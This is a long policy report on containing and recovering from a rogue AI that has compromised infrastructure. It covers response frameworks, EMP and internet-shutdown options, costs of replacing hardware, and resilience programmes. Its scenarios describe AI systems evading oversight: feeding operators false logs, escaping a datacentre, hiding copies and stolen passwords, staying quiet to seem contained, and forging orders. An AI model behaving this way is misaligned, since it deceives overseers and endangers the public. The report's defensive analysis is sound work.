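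Even a government that was sure of the threat might lack the legal authority to stop it in time. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough. In the study's scenario, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented datacentre. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while feeding the company false logs. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted version and so can't switch it off.

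In this case a court could order the datacentre to shut the agent down, but that would take time. Disconnecting the building from the grid might not help, because datacentres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues also accept that a power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can move elsewhere faster than officials can act. Even if it worked, the few hundred victims would still have to decide whether to clean, rebuild or replace their machines.

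### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, sets out three stages of response once people have detected such an AI and confirmed the threat. Containment restricts the datacentres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the AI depends on. Neutralisation removes the threat while those restrictions are still in place. Recovery repairs the damage done by the AI and by the restrictions.

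The framework has three severity classes. It also distinguishes an AI that resists control from an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to intervene.

| Class | Extent of the restrictions | If an AI is resisting | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a single facility | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic cut-offs and points where a person must approve |
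| 1 | Significant parts of critical infrastructure | Network shutdowns and loss of access to computing power | Emergency shutdown orders and splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

If the problem is an accident, disconnecting the systems usually ends it, so an automatic cut-off can work much like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. But an AI that resists will adapt, so each restriction has to stay in place until responders verify that the threat is gone.

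Gruetzemacher argues that responders should use a class of containment only when the AI threatens roughly as much damage as the containment would cause. Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so they make sense only against an imminent takeover. Gruetzemacher's example for Class 0 is an agent that escapes from a datacentre onto the internet and spreads malicious software before its operators stop it and move their tests somewhere more secure. The Hugging Face intrusion two months later would also fall into Class 0, but OpenAI needed more than one clean-up.

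Lifting containment early is dangerous because disconnecting an AI removes its opportunities to act but not its abilities, hidden copies or stolen passwords. Once the networks are back, it can try again, perhaps knowing more about how people respond.

Officials would be under great pressure to reconnect, because every day without networks would do more damage. A contained AI would also have good reason to stay quiet, which could look just like success. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal use, but acknowledges as a limitation that the framework leaves out detection and verification. Without them, responders can't know when neutralisation is complete. The framework also has little on cooperation between countries, although an AI spread across many machines would almost certainly cross borders.

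### Would new hardware be enough?

Gruetzemacher argues that the only sure way to neutralise an AI is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing compromised infrastructure would let people use digital systems again with nearly complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage were near-existential.

That is probably right at the scale of a country or the world, but it is too pessimistic for smaller cases, which the framework was not written for. Barracuda told customers to replace their email filters because of spying, and American telecom companies are removing Chinese equipment without proof that anyone used it to spy. Organisations will replace equipment after much less than a catastrophe if the affected part is small or if somebody else pays.

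The claim about confidence needs more qualification. New equipment doesn't get rid of what people copy across or what survives elsewhere.

Data is the hardest thing to leave behind because a hospital, for example, can't treat patients without their records. Along with the records, people might carry over old code, passwords, model weights, or settings like the ones that hid a back door in Barracuda's devices.

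The risk also grows with the number of organisations restoring old files. If 10,000 organisations each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of bringing back a working foothold, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. A full set of weights might be large enough to stand out in a small hospital's backup, but a few altered lines in a program would not.

In Gruetzemacher's own example, an AI's weights are split across household devices, which would remain even if every datacentre and router were replaced. People would have to replace those devices too or keep them off the new network permanently, which would be hard to enforce for billions of phones, televisions and cameras.

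New hardware gives nearly complete confidence that a system is no longer compromised only if people also start with new passwords, software they trust and very little old data. That may be acceptable for a company's payment system or a government's emergency network. A whole economy would lose so much by starting again this way that officials would probably restore more from the old systems than was safe.

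### Nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and AI hunters

If replacement is too slow or expensive, a government might consider attacking the AI directly. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND's Vermeer (2025) examined three methods that could in theory work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He found none of them reliable.

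The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below by causing voltage surges in their wiring. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large datacentres may be similarly shielded.

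Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake this for the start of a nuclear war and fire back. People would have to set one off to know how much equipment the pulses would destroy. The pulses could badly damage the electricity grid, while an AI with shielded machines or stored copies might recover before people did. They would destroy many of the old machines, but also much of what people needed to make new ones.

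Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but there is no single switch. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.
- Governments could shut down the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Of the 12 organisations that run them, nine are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the addresses and use them directly.
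- People could disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest of these buildings and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without using the internet. Maersk and Hugging Face both depended on outside help, which would be far harder to arrange offline. A shutdown could still protect a rebuild if the clean machines, software and instructions were already in place.

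The third method is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer", would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two methods, partly because a hunter could use whole datacentres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power wherever it could. But nobody has built such a program for this purpose. A program restricted enough to stay under its makers' control might lose to an AI with no such limits, and a less restricted one might go rogue itself.

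Gruetzemacher would use hunters after containment, because hunters can't quickly cut an AI off from power or networks. That seems sensible, but owners still wouldn't know for certain whether their old machines were safe to keep. They would have to trust a hunter's report that it had found everything, just as federal agencies had to trust their own searches after SolarWinds.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to one datacentre, and he suggests that coordinated local and national responses may work better than global ones if governments plan them beforehand. His findings make it unwise to rely on a last-minute global remedy, but they don't rule out containing an AI in one region while people rebuild there. The field is still small. Vermeer also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed his paper before publication, so their agreement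 is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### Defending against a far more capable AI

A rebuild also needs defences that keep the AI out of the new machines. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building one with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If they are right, people would have no chance to replace the compromised infrastructure.

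In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose a less pessimistic hypothesis to test: engineers could base defences on the limits of physics, computation and information theory, which even a superintelligence would have to obey. They accept that perfect defence may be impossible, so they aim to make attacks slower, more resource-intensive and easier to detect.

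They illustrate this with two people who want to exchange a message without an AI reading it. As the AI becomes more capable, the two keep their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt post-quantum encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message, which they use once to scramble it and then destroy. Without the list, an encrypted five-letter word could equally well be any five-letter word, so no AI, however intelligent, can work out which one it is.

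The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make this example more relevant, because a one-time pad's security does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard. Somebody has to deliver the pad's numbers by hand and keep them secret. That is manageable for written orders, since a 16-gigabyte memory stick would cover 1,000 messages of about 1,500 words every day for more than four years. The computers that encrypt and decrypt the messages must also be uncompromised, or the AI could read the messages there.

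The best criticism comes from *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, which points out that people have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and an attacker can get around shielding or encryption by manipulating someone with access. Checking and rechecking defences could take years, which would be too long if AI improved quickly. There is also far too much to protect, including weapons, water supplies, nuclear plants and self-driving cars, and a superintelligence might invent attacks that nobody had prepared for.

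Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but that took a great deal of planning and probably people to carry it inside. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to impose that kind of difficulty, and they never claimed that an air gap was impossible to cross, so Stuxnet doesn't refute them. The objection about scale is harder to answer. Engineers might protect one emergency network very thoroughly, but applying the same care to every hospital and power station would be enormously expensive.

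Both sides see some promise in requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three people independently, it would have a one in 1,000 chance of persuading them all. In practice the chances would not be independent, since the AI could show all three the same forged order. Each person would need a separate way to check the order, such as visiting the person who supposedly gave it.

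Other researchers also take irreversible loss of control seriously. *Sovereign Agents*, from CNAS, the think tank behind the 2024 proposal for licensed chips, examines how it might happen. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) highlights the study's warning about agents that people could not switch off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts incidents in which corrective measures don't work at the top of its severity scale. But the institute expects loss of control to develop gradually in most cases, which would give people some time to respond before it reached that level.

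Gruetzemacher wants to use that time to make otherwise unrecoverable situations recoverable, though still very damaging. One proposal is for robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their permission through a check built into the hardware. Another is for power stations to have physical shutdown controls that no software can override. A replacement programme would be a good opportunity to add such controls, since owners would be installing new equipment anyway. But if nobody had designed and tested the controls beforehand, owners would probably reinstall the old designs.

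## An estimate of cost and time at three scales

The exercises and frameworks on loss of control include no estimate of what replacing the machines would cost or how long it would take. The rough estimate below is based on records of how fast Maersk, Ireland's health service and the American telecom companies worked and what they spent. The arithmetic is original to this report. Where no record exists, it uses a labeled assumption, so readers can change any number they doubt and recalculate.

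On these figures, one organisation could replace its computers within two to 16 months of discovering the AI. A national sector would need six months to three and a half years, and a large country 15 months to five and a half years. Replacing the world's computers would take roughly four to nine years, assuming people could still trust the factories.

### The formula for time

Total time = detection + scoping + the longer of hands-on work and hardware supply + verification

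Detection runs from the AI's arrival until somebody notices it. Scoping is finding out what it reached. Staff can set up machines while waiting for later deliveries, so hands-on work and supply overlap, and the slower of the two determines when the machines are ready. Verification is the checking and monitoring that owners do before they rely on the new systems.

Replacement work starts only after the compromise is detected. The longer detection takes, the more machines have to be replaced and the fewer clean backups remain. The totals below are therefore given both with and without detection time.

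### How fast people can work

Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs in ten days, or about 4,500 a day. A country the size of the United States, where about 160 million people have jobs, could plausibly have 100 million work computers. At Maersk's rate, one team like Maersk's would need about 22,200 days, or 61 years, to reinstall them all, and 200 such teams would need 111 days.

That rate comes from the company's chairman, and another account of the same recovery implies a slower one. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* reports more than 60,000 infected PCs and a five-week rebuild, or about 1,700 PCs a day if staff rebuilt them all. Ireland's health service was slower still, recovering some 87,000 systems in 130 days, or about 670 a day.

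| Rate taken from | Machines per day | 100 million machines, one team | 100 million machines, 200 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, by its chairman's account | 4,500 | 61 years | 111 days |
| Maersk, by Deloitte's account | 1,700 | 160 years | 290 days |
| Ireland's health service | 670 | 409 years | 2 years |

If we assume 500 people per team, 200 teams would need 100,000 people. A large country has that many IT workers, but they already maintain the systems that the AI has compromised, and their employers would not want to lend them out.

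The fastest row looks optimistic compared with the recovery from the CrowdStrike outage. In that row, 200 teams working at Maersk's best rate would reinstall 900,000 computers a day in a single country. After the outage, owners worldwide restored at most about 1.5 million a day, mostly by deleting one file. The slower rows are therefore probably more accurate.

PCs are also easier to restore than applications. Maersk had to reinstall 2,500 applications as well, and old applications delayed the British Library's recovery for years. Adding people can't speed up this work when only two employees understand a program.

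### What the factories can supply

The research firm IDC forecast in December that the world would produce 255 million PCs in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005 (TechSpot, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*, 2026). It expected phone production to fall from 1.09 billion to 953 million over the same period. In July, *General-purpose server shipments surge, boosting Taiwanese connector makers* (Tu, 2026) forecast nearly 20 million servers for 2026. The total may be closer to 19 million, because *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) forecast only 4.89 million for the fourth quarter, the strongest of the year.

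The number of units in use is harder to find, so the table gives estimates based on recent yearly sales multiplied by an assumed working life. The last column shows how long the factories would need to replace everything if they made nothing for anyone else.

| Equipment | Recent yearly sales | Assumed life | In use | Forecast output | Years to replace all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 275 million | 5.5 years | 1.5 billion | 227 million a year | 6.6 |
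| Phones | 1.18 billion | 4 years | 4.7 billion | 953 million a year | 5 |
| Servers | 16 million | 5 years | 80 million | 20 million a year | 4 |

Output is falling because of a shortage of memory chips. According to IDC, AI companies and datacentre operators have secured about half of world memory production through long-term agreements and orders. DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that prices of the most common working memory have more than doubled since the end of 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 68% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, although AI and server customers will probably get much of the new capacity first.

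Ordinary buyers are already the last to get servers. In the second quarter of 2026, the big American cloud companies bought 11.6% more servers than in the previous quarter, while shipments from the brands that sell to other businesses fell by 5.6%, according to DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026). Tu (2026), in *Global server demand is set to stay strong through 2027*, expects long waits and high prices to continue through 2027.

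A government trying to redirect supplies might also struggle to find out who has them. *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) quotes a supply-chain source who said some companies avoid talking about their shortages because they fear suppliers will send the parts elsewhere.

Manufacturers shipped about 296 million PCs in 2025 and could presumably do so again in an emergency if they had enough memory. At that rate, replacing the world's PCs would take about five years instead of six and a half. Governments that had just switched off the AI datacentres could claim the memory meant for those sites. But much of it is a special type built for AI chips, and factories would need months to switch to making PC memory.

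Replacement is easier for a single company. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that distributors were worried in October about having too many PCs in stock, because they had bought early to beat the price rises. Buying ten thousand laptops from that stock would hardly affect anyone else. They would also have left the factory some months earlier, so a recent AI would have had less chance to tamper with them during manufacture.

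Network equipment ranges from home routers to telecom companies' central switches, so a single production figure is not useful. The American telecom programme is a better guide. Fully funded projects in that programme can take nearly two years.

Industrial controllers are probably the slowest to replace. Factories and utilities usually change them during planned shutdowns, which can be years apart, because engineers have to test each program with the machinery it runs. A reasonable assumption for an emergency is six months to two years per plant, including delivery. A government could shorten this by accepting less testing, but that would risk causing the kinds of failures the replacement is meant to prevent, such as burst pipes and power cuts.

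### Adding up the time

The table applies the formula at four sizes, with the largest scale split into a country and the world. All figures are in months, and the totals are rounded.

| | One organisation | One national sector | A large country | The world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10,000 PCs | 5 million devices | 100 million PCs | 1.5 billion PCs |
| Teams | Its own staff and contractors | 20 | 200 | 3,000 |
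| Detection | 0.25–7 | 0.25–7 | 0.25–7 | 0.25–7 |
| Scoping | 0.25–2 | 1–6 | 2–12 | 2–12 |
| Hands-on work | 0.3–4 | 2–12 | 4–25 | 4–25 |
| Hardware supply | 1–12 | 3–24 | 11–42 | 40–79 |
| Verification | 0.5–2 | 2–12 | 2–12 | 2–12 |
| **Total after discovery** | **2–16** | **6–42** | **15–66** | **44–103** |
| **Total with detection** | **2–23** | **6–49** | **15–73** | **44–110** |

The sector is American health care, scaled up from Ireland's. Its five million devices equal about eight days of world PC production, so a shortage of PCs would not delay replacement for long. But hospitals also depend on specialised equipment that few companies make, so the supply range comes from the telecom programme rather than from PC production.

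Detection time ranges from about a week, as at Hugging Face, to seven months, as in one of Anthropic's cases. Detection could take much longer, since Salt Typhoon stayed hidden for about five years. The scoping figures are assumptions. They range from the few days that Hugging Face needed to a year for a country, which would have to list its machines before it could investigate them.

For one organisation, the hands-on work would take between ten days, as at Maersk, and 130 days, as in Ireland, assuming that a smaller company has a proportionally smaller team. The estimates for the larger scales use the Maersk and Irish daily rates. Equipment for one organisation would take between one month to arrive, our assumption for stock laptops, and 12 months, the wait NfinityLink expected for central network equipment.

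The range of supply times for the country reflects how much of the world's PC production it might receive. The United States normally buys roughly a quarter, and at that share it would take 21 months to get 100 million PCs. It would take 11 months with half of world production and 42 months with an eighth. The low figure for the world assumes that people could manage with half as many computers as they have now.

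The time estimate for verification at the larger scales starts at 60 days, which is how long CISA told agencies to keep monitoring after an eviction. The upper limit of a year is an assumption and may be too low, given the lasting doubts about Salt Typhoon.

Each total would reach its low or high figure only if every line did, so something in between is more likely. The stages would also overlap. For example, a hospital could order laptops while it was still investigating.

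In a clean rebuild, owners keep their existing hardware, so the estimate no longer includes supplying replacements. One organisation would then need one to eight months, roughly half the time for full replacement, and a large country would need eight months to four years. Rebuilding worldwide would save years. A rebuild leaves any altered firmware in place, but at world scale owners might have no other choice.

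Even the shortest national estimate, 15 months, is a long time to keep an AI contained. No rich country has tried to live without its ordinary networks for close to that long.

### Equipment and labour

The American telecom programme's approved costs average roughly $40 million for each of its 126 main projects. The real average is a little lower, because the total appears to include Level 3's separate applications. Multiplying this average by the number of organisations in a larger replacement gives a poor estimate of its cost.

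Costs vary widely between projects, and the average covers equipment from only two manufacturers. Larger programmes can design a network once and copy it, and can get bulk discounts. But when everyone buys at once, prices rise and skilled crews become scarce. A programme with a hundred times as many projects would cost about $500 billion at $40 million each. If the price per project fell by 10% each time the number of projects doubled, the total would be about $250 billion, and if it rose by 10%, about $940 billion.

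The second of these is more likely at present. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports IDC's forecasts that the average phone will cost $682 in 2027, after rises of 28.7% and 16.5% in two years, and that PC prices will rise another 15.7%. These increases come from ordinary competition for memory. An emergency in several countries would add to them.

Costing the machines directly gives a second estimate, using these inputs:

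- **PCs:** $1,250 each. IDC valued the 2026 PC market at $274 billion in March, according to 3DTested's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages* (2026), a weak source. That is about $1,100 per PC, before the rise expected in 2027.
- **Servers:** $10,000 to $30,000 each, which is an assumption for ordinary servers. AI servers cost far more. Ireland's health service had about 64 servers for every 1,000 other devices, and the estimate uses the same ratio.
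- **Restoration:** $700 to $5,500 per device for labour, software and outside help. The low figure divides Ireland's first-year spending by the number of systems it recovered. The high one divides Maersk's losses by its reinstalled machines, so it also includes some lost business.

An organisation with 10,000 PCs would pay between $26 million and $87 million. The telecom average falls inside that range, but partly by coincidence, since phone masts and office laptops have little in common. The same unit prices give $13 billion to $43 billion for the health sector and $260 billion to $870 billion for the country. Assuming $40 million for each of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals would give $240 billion, more than five times the top of the direct estimate for the whole health sector.

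Replacing the world's PCs, phones and servers alone would cost about $6 trillion to $7.5 trillion at 2027 prices. Nobody could buy them at those prices, because factories could not make them in time.

Replacement can be worth its cost for a single organisation. Suppose it costs $60 million more than eviction, and a foothold has a 17% chance of surviving eviction, as in the earlier example of a good search that finds nothing. If replacement removed nearly all of that risk, it would be worth buying when the AI's return would cost more than about $350 million. With poor logs and a 38% chance of survival, the threshold falls to about $160 million. A large carmaker or bank could easily lose more than either amount, but a small school district would not.

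### What each day offline costs

Downtime may cost more than new equipment. Delta's outage after the CrowdStrike update cost it about $100 million a day for five days. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, or £50 million for each of the 38 days before production restarted. At that rate, another month's wait for servers would cost more than most organisations would pay for all their new equipment.

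Published estimates of the cost to a whole country vary widely. In a 2016 study for Facebook, Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country loses about $24 million a day for every 10 million people during an internet shutdown. For the United States, that is around $800 million a day. The estimate is old, and it covers a temporary loss of the internet, whereas in a replacement the computers themselves would be out of use.

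Maersk's losses suggest a much higher number. The company lost 20% of its volume while working "essentially without IT", as the trade site CIO Dive put it. If the American economy, which produces about $32 trillion a year, lost the same share of its output, the cost would be about $17 billion a day. Fifty days of this would cost as much as the highest estimate for buying and installing the country's new equipment. Even 20% may be too low, because most of Maersk's customers, banks and ports had working computers.

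The total cost therefore depends more on what is left running than on the price of PCs. A country that kept nine-tenths of its economy working through a two-year replacement could pay less than one that shut down completely for four months. But to do so, it would have to leave many suspect machines connected, and the AI could use them to retake the clean ones.

### When cleaning never finishes

A simple model from the study of infectious disease shows how this could happen. Let i be the share of machines that the AI controls. Each day the share changes by:

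βi(1 − i) − γi

The first term represents spread, where β is the number of machines that one infected machine would take over in a day if all the others were clean. The term includes (1 − i) because fewer clean machines are left to take over as i rises. The second term represents cleaning, where γ is the share of infected machines that staff clean each day. A cleaned machine can be infected again.

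The infected share stops changing when the two terms are equal. If any machines are infected, this happens when i = 1 − γ/β. With β at 0.10 and γ at 0.05, i is 0.5, so half the machines stay infected indefinitely.

Suppose a company has 100,000 machines and all of them are infected. Cleaning reduces the infected share to 56% after 30 days and 51% after 60, and the share then levels off at about half. From then on, staff clean 2,500 machines a day and the AI reinfects 2,500. Every 40 days they clean as many machines as the company owns without reducing the infected share. If only 1% of machines are infected at the start, the AI still spreads until it holds about half of them.

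| Spread (β) | Cleaning (γ) | Result, starting with every machine infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | Half stay infected |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | A fifth stay infected |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | Down to 1% after 143 days |
| 0 | 0.05 | Down to 1% after 92 days |

The last row shows the effect of a separate new network. Staff work no faster than in the first row, but a machine that has moved to the new network can't be infected from the old one, so they never have to redo it. They could get the same result by disconnecting every machine until its turn came, but the outage would be longer.

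Cleaning in place is much harder at larger scales. A team as fast as Maersk's could wipe about 4.5% of a 100,000-machine network each day, but two hundred such teams could wipe only 0.9% of a country's 100 million machines a day. An AI could then survive with a β just over 0.009, even if its reach took 11 weeks to double. NotPetya spread through Maersk in hours. At national scale, then, people would have to stop the spread before cleaning could work.

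A separate network gives this protection only while it stays separate. If one infected machine joined a new network of 100,000, and nobody cleaned the machines because everyone believed the network was safe, the AI would control half the network after about 115 days at the same rate of spread.

Stolen passwords are another way in, and they work even if no infected machine connects. Suppose they let the AI take over one in every 1,000 clean machines each day from outside. With no other spread, and with staff still cleaning 5% of infected machines a day, about 2% of the network would stay infected until the passwords were changed.

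The model is far simpler than a real attack, and two of its simplifications probably make it too optimistic. It treats all machines as equally connected and equally valuable, when one login server may be worth thousands of laptops. It also assumes a constant rate of spread, when a capable AI could stay quiet while people were looking and spread quickly once they relaxed. But the model also leaves out that staff can lower β as they work, by cleaning the most connected machines first and blocking the routes the AI uses.

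### The three scales compared

The costs in the table leave out most losses from the outage. The last two columns are judgements based on the estimates and cases above.

| Scale | Time after discovery | Equipment and restoration | Binding constraint | Failure most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 2 to 16 months | $26 million to $87 million | Delivery of servers and central network equipment | Staff carry a working password or an altered setting into the new network |
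| One national sector | 6 months to 3.5 years | $13 billion to $43 billion | Specialised equipment, and people who can install it, when every owner wants them at once | One owner reconnects a suspect machine too early and the AI spreads to the others |
| A whole country or the world | 15 months to 5.5 years for a country, about 4 to 9 years for the world | $260 billion to $870 billion for a country, at least $6 trillion for the world | Factory output, especially of memory chips | Shortages of food, power and medicine force officials to reconnect the old machines before enough new ones arrive |

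## Preparations that would make a partial rebuild possible

Officials would be under less pressure to reconnect suspect machines if power, water and medical care could run without them. Maintaining those services would take far less equipment than replacing everything, but most of the preparation has to happen before the crisis.

Governments have started planning for such rebuilds, though with foreign hackers in mind. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure, sets two goals. Companies should be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while still delivering essential services, and they should be able to rebuild those systems completely. The agency wants companies to be able to rebuild in case they doubt that they can evict an intruder or can no longer trust their ordinary backups,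 and a hidden AI would create both problems.

The United States launched its own CI Fortify programme on 5 May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it advises operators to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise replacing systems or working by hand in case isolation fails. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that operators should assume that phones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable and that intruders may already be in their control systems. The programme is not binding. Britain and Canada have related programmes.

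Three months is a demanding goal, and the Australian agency accepts that operators may struggle at first to isolate themselves completely. By the estimate above, even the fastest replacement of a national sector would take six months, so operators would have to rebuild their vital systems while isolated or stay cut off for longer.

### Choosing the minimum services

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint advice, *CI Fortify* (July 2026), explains how to choose what to protect. A company first finds the smallest set of systems that can deliver its critical service. It then lists the customers that others depend on, such as military bases and emergency services, and sets a target for supplying them, in megawatts or gallons a day.

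Suppose, using invented figures, that a water company decides 40% of its normal volume would cover drinking water and hospitals. It might find that two of its five treatment plants can supply this, and that those plants need only 30 of its 400 controllers. Setting the target helps because the company then knows which 30 controllers to buy spares for.

Hidden dependencies can make such a plan fail. A plant that seems independent may use the head office's login system, get the time from an internet server, or keep the only copies of its controllers' firmware on an office server. Because a test of one system can miss these dependencies, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems.

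Governments face the same problem across industries. Water pumps need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel depots need electricity too. The table gives a suggested order for restoring services on trusted equipment. The order is a judgement, and each country would have to adapt it.

| Order | Service | Smallest useful version | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency communications | Radio and satellite links between ministers and control rooms | Generators with fuel in the tank |
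| 2 | Electricity | Supply to hospitals, waterworks and fuel depots | A power station that can start by itself |
| 3 | Water and sewage | Pumping and disinfection at reduced volume | Electricity and chemicals |
| 4 | Fuel and food deliveries | Fixed routes to a short list of depots and shops | Electricity and working phones |
| 5 | Hospital computers | Medicines, test results and recent patient records | Electricity and clean copies of the records |
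| 6 | Payments | Cash and limited withdrawals | Communications and account balances |
| 7 | Government records | Identity, benefits and land records that staff can read but not change | Clean servers and copies |

Hospitals would treat patients throughout, using generators and paper records. Their computers come fifth only because they are of little use until power and supplies are reliable.

### Restarting a power grid under attack

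The United States has rehearsed restarting its electricity supply more thoroughly than restarting any other service. After a total blackout, engineers carry out what is called a black start. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with one that can start without outside power, use it to power the next, and so on.

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the RADICS programme to make a black start possible during a cyberattack. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020. Researchers built a small working grid on Plum Island, an isolated federal research site off Long Island. Volunteers from power companies had to bring electricity to one essential building while hackers tried to stop them.

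One exercise ran from 1 to 7 November 2018, according to Defense One (2018). E&E News reported that it used live 13,200-volt lines and tested seven research projects. Newman (2018) described a simulated attack that cut the power at all seven low-voltage substations, forcing the crews to start again. These exercises are better practice for dealing with an AI than Maersk's recovery was, because Maersk's staff never had to rebuild while an attacker was still active.

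The last exercise took five days and involved three power companies. Staff from utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, which researchers had previously run. DARPA concluded that the tools could detect threats on a grid. The tools also included separate emergency networks that let responders communicate without using compromised ones.

The programme aimed to restore power within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. DARPA does not say in its account whether the crews achieved this, and an exercise on a few miniature substations can't show how long it would take to restore a national grid. Engineers who lose their control software still have to model tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand, which takes weeks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a prototype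 that does this modelling in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop, so a power company could keep copies on a few machines in a safe.

DARPA also found that responders had no good way to examine or repair an infected grid device. A research team has designed a port for this purpose, but manufacturers would have to build it into new equipment. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the exercises have continued as Liberty Eclipse, a training programme that the Department of Energy runs for utilities.

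### Bank vaults and Estonia's data embassy

American banks have prepared for the loss of their records. In 2014 hackers wiped the computers of Sony Pictures, including its backups, and the company needed 27 days to restore basic operations. The US Treasury and the banks then simulated a similar attack on a bank. The exercise led the industry to set up a non-profit called Sheltered Harbor in 2015, according to the group's *Norges Overview Deck* (2025).

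Every night, each participating bank copies its customers' account data into a vault. The data is encrypted, nobody can change it, and the vault is separate from the bank's other systems, according to ICBA, a trade group for small banks. All the banks use the same format, so a partner chosen in advance can read the data. The aim is to restore accounts within 48 hours, according to PCBB (2019). Customers could then use their money while the bank spent weeks repairing everything else.

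In 2019 large banks paid $50,000 to take part in the scheme and smaller banks paid between $250 and $25,000, though running the vault presumably costs extra. By June 2025 the scheme covered about 72% of American deposit accounts.

*Thwarting Data Nightmares* (Martin, 2022) reported that no bank had needed its vault by December 2022. Sheltered Harbor, the organisation behind the vault specification, is now closing. According to *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down*, its parent company, FS-ISAC, which shares security information among financial firms, will keep the specification available to its members. Banks can therefore go on using their vaults, but the announcement does not mention who will certify them.

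Nightly copies of a bank's records are a good defence against sudden destruction, but a hidden AI could spend months making small changes to balances, and the copies would include those changes. The bank could reduce this risk by also keeping one copy from each month for two years and comparing these with statements its customers had printed.

Estonia protects government records in a similar way. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of its most important databases, including the population, land and business registers, in a Luxembourg datacentre that has much the same legal protection as an embassy. Estonia wanted the state to be able to function after an invasion or a major cyberattack, and it publishes some official records, including its laws, only in digital form. But if the copies are kept up to date over a network connection, distance does little to stop an AI, and Estonia would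 also need offline copies.

Neither scheme preserves the programs that a rebuild would need. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to keep tested offline copies of firmware and settings for their vital systems. To prepare for a misaligned AI, operators would also need copies that predate it. They could seal a full set, including installation keys and any program that normally has to contact its maker, each time they adopted a new generation of AI model. Each set would predate later models, but its owners would still have to verify that the software was clean.

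### Spare equipment and manual work

A reserve for essential services would cost much less than full replacement. At the prices used in the estimate above, storing 50 PCs for each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, plus servers in the same proportion as Ireland's health service has, would cost about $570 million to $950 million. That is $110 million to $190 million a year if the government replaced everything every five years. Storage and staff would be extra. The 300,000 PCs equal about half a day of world production, so buying them would not strain the market.

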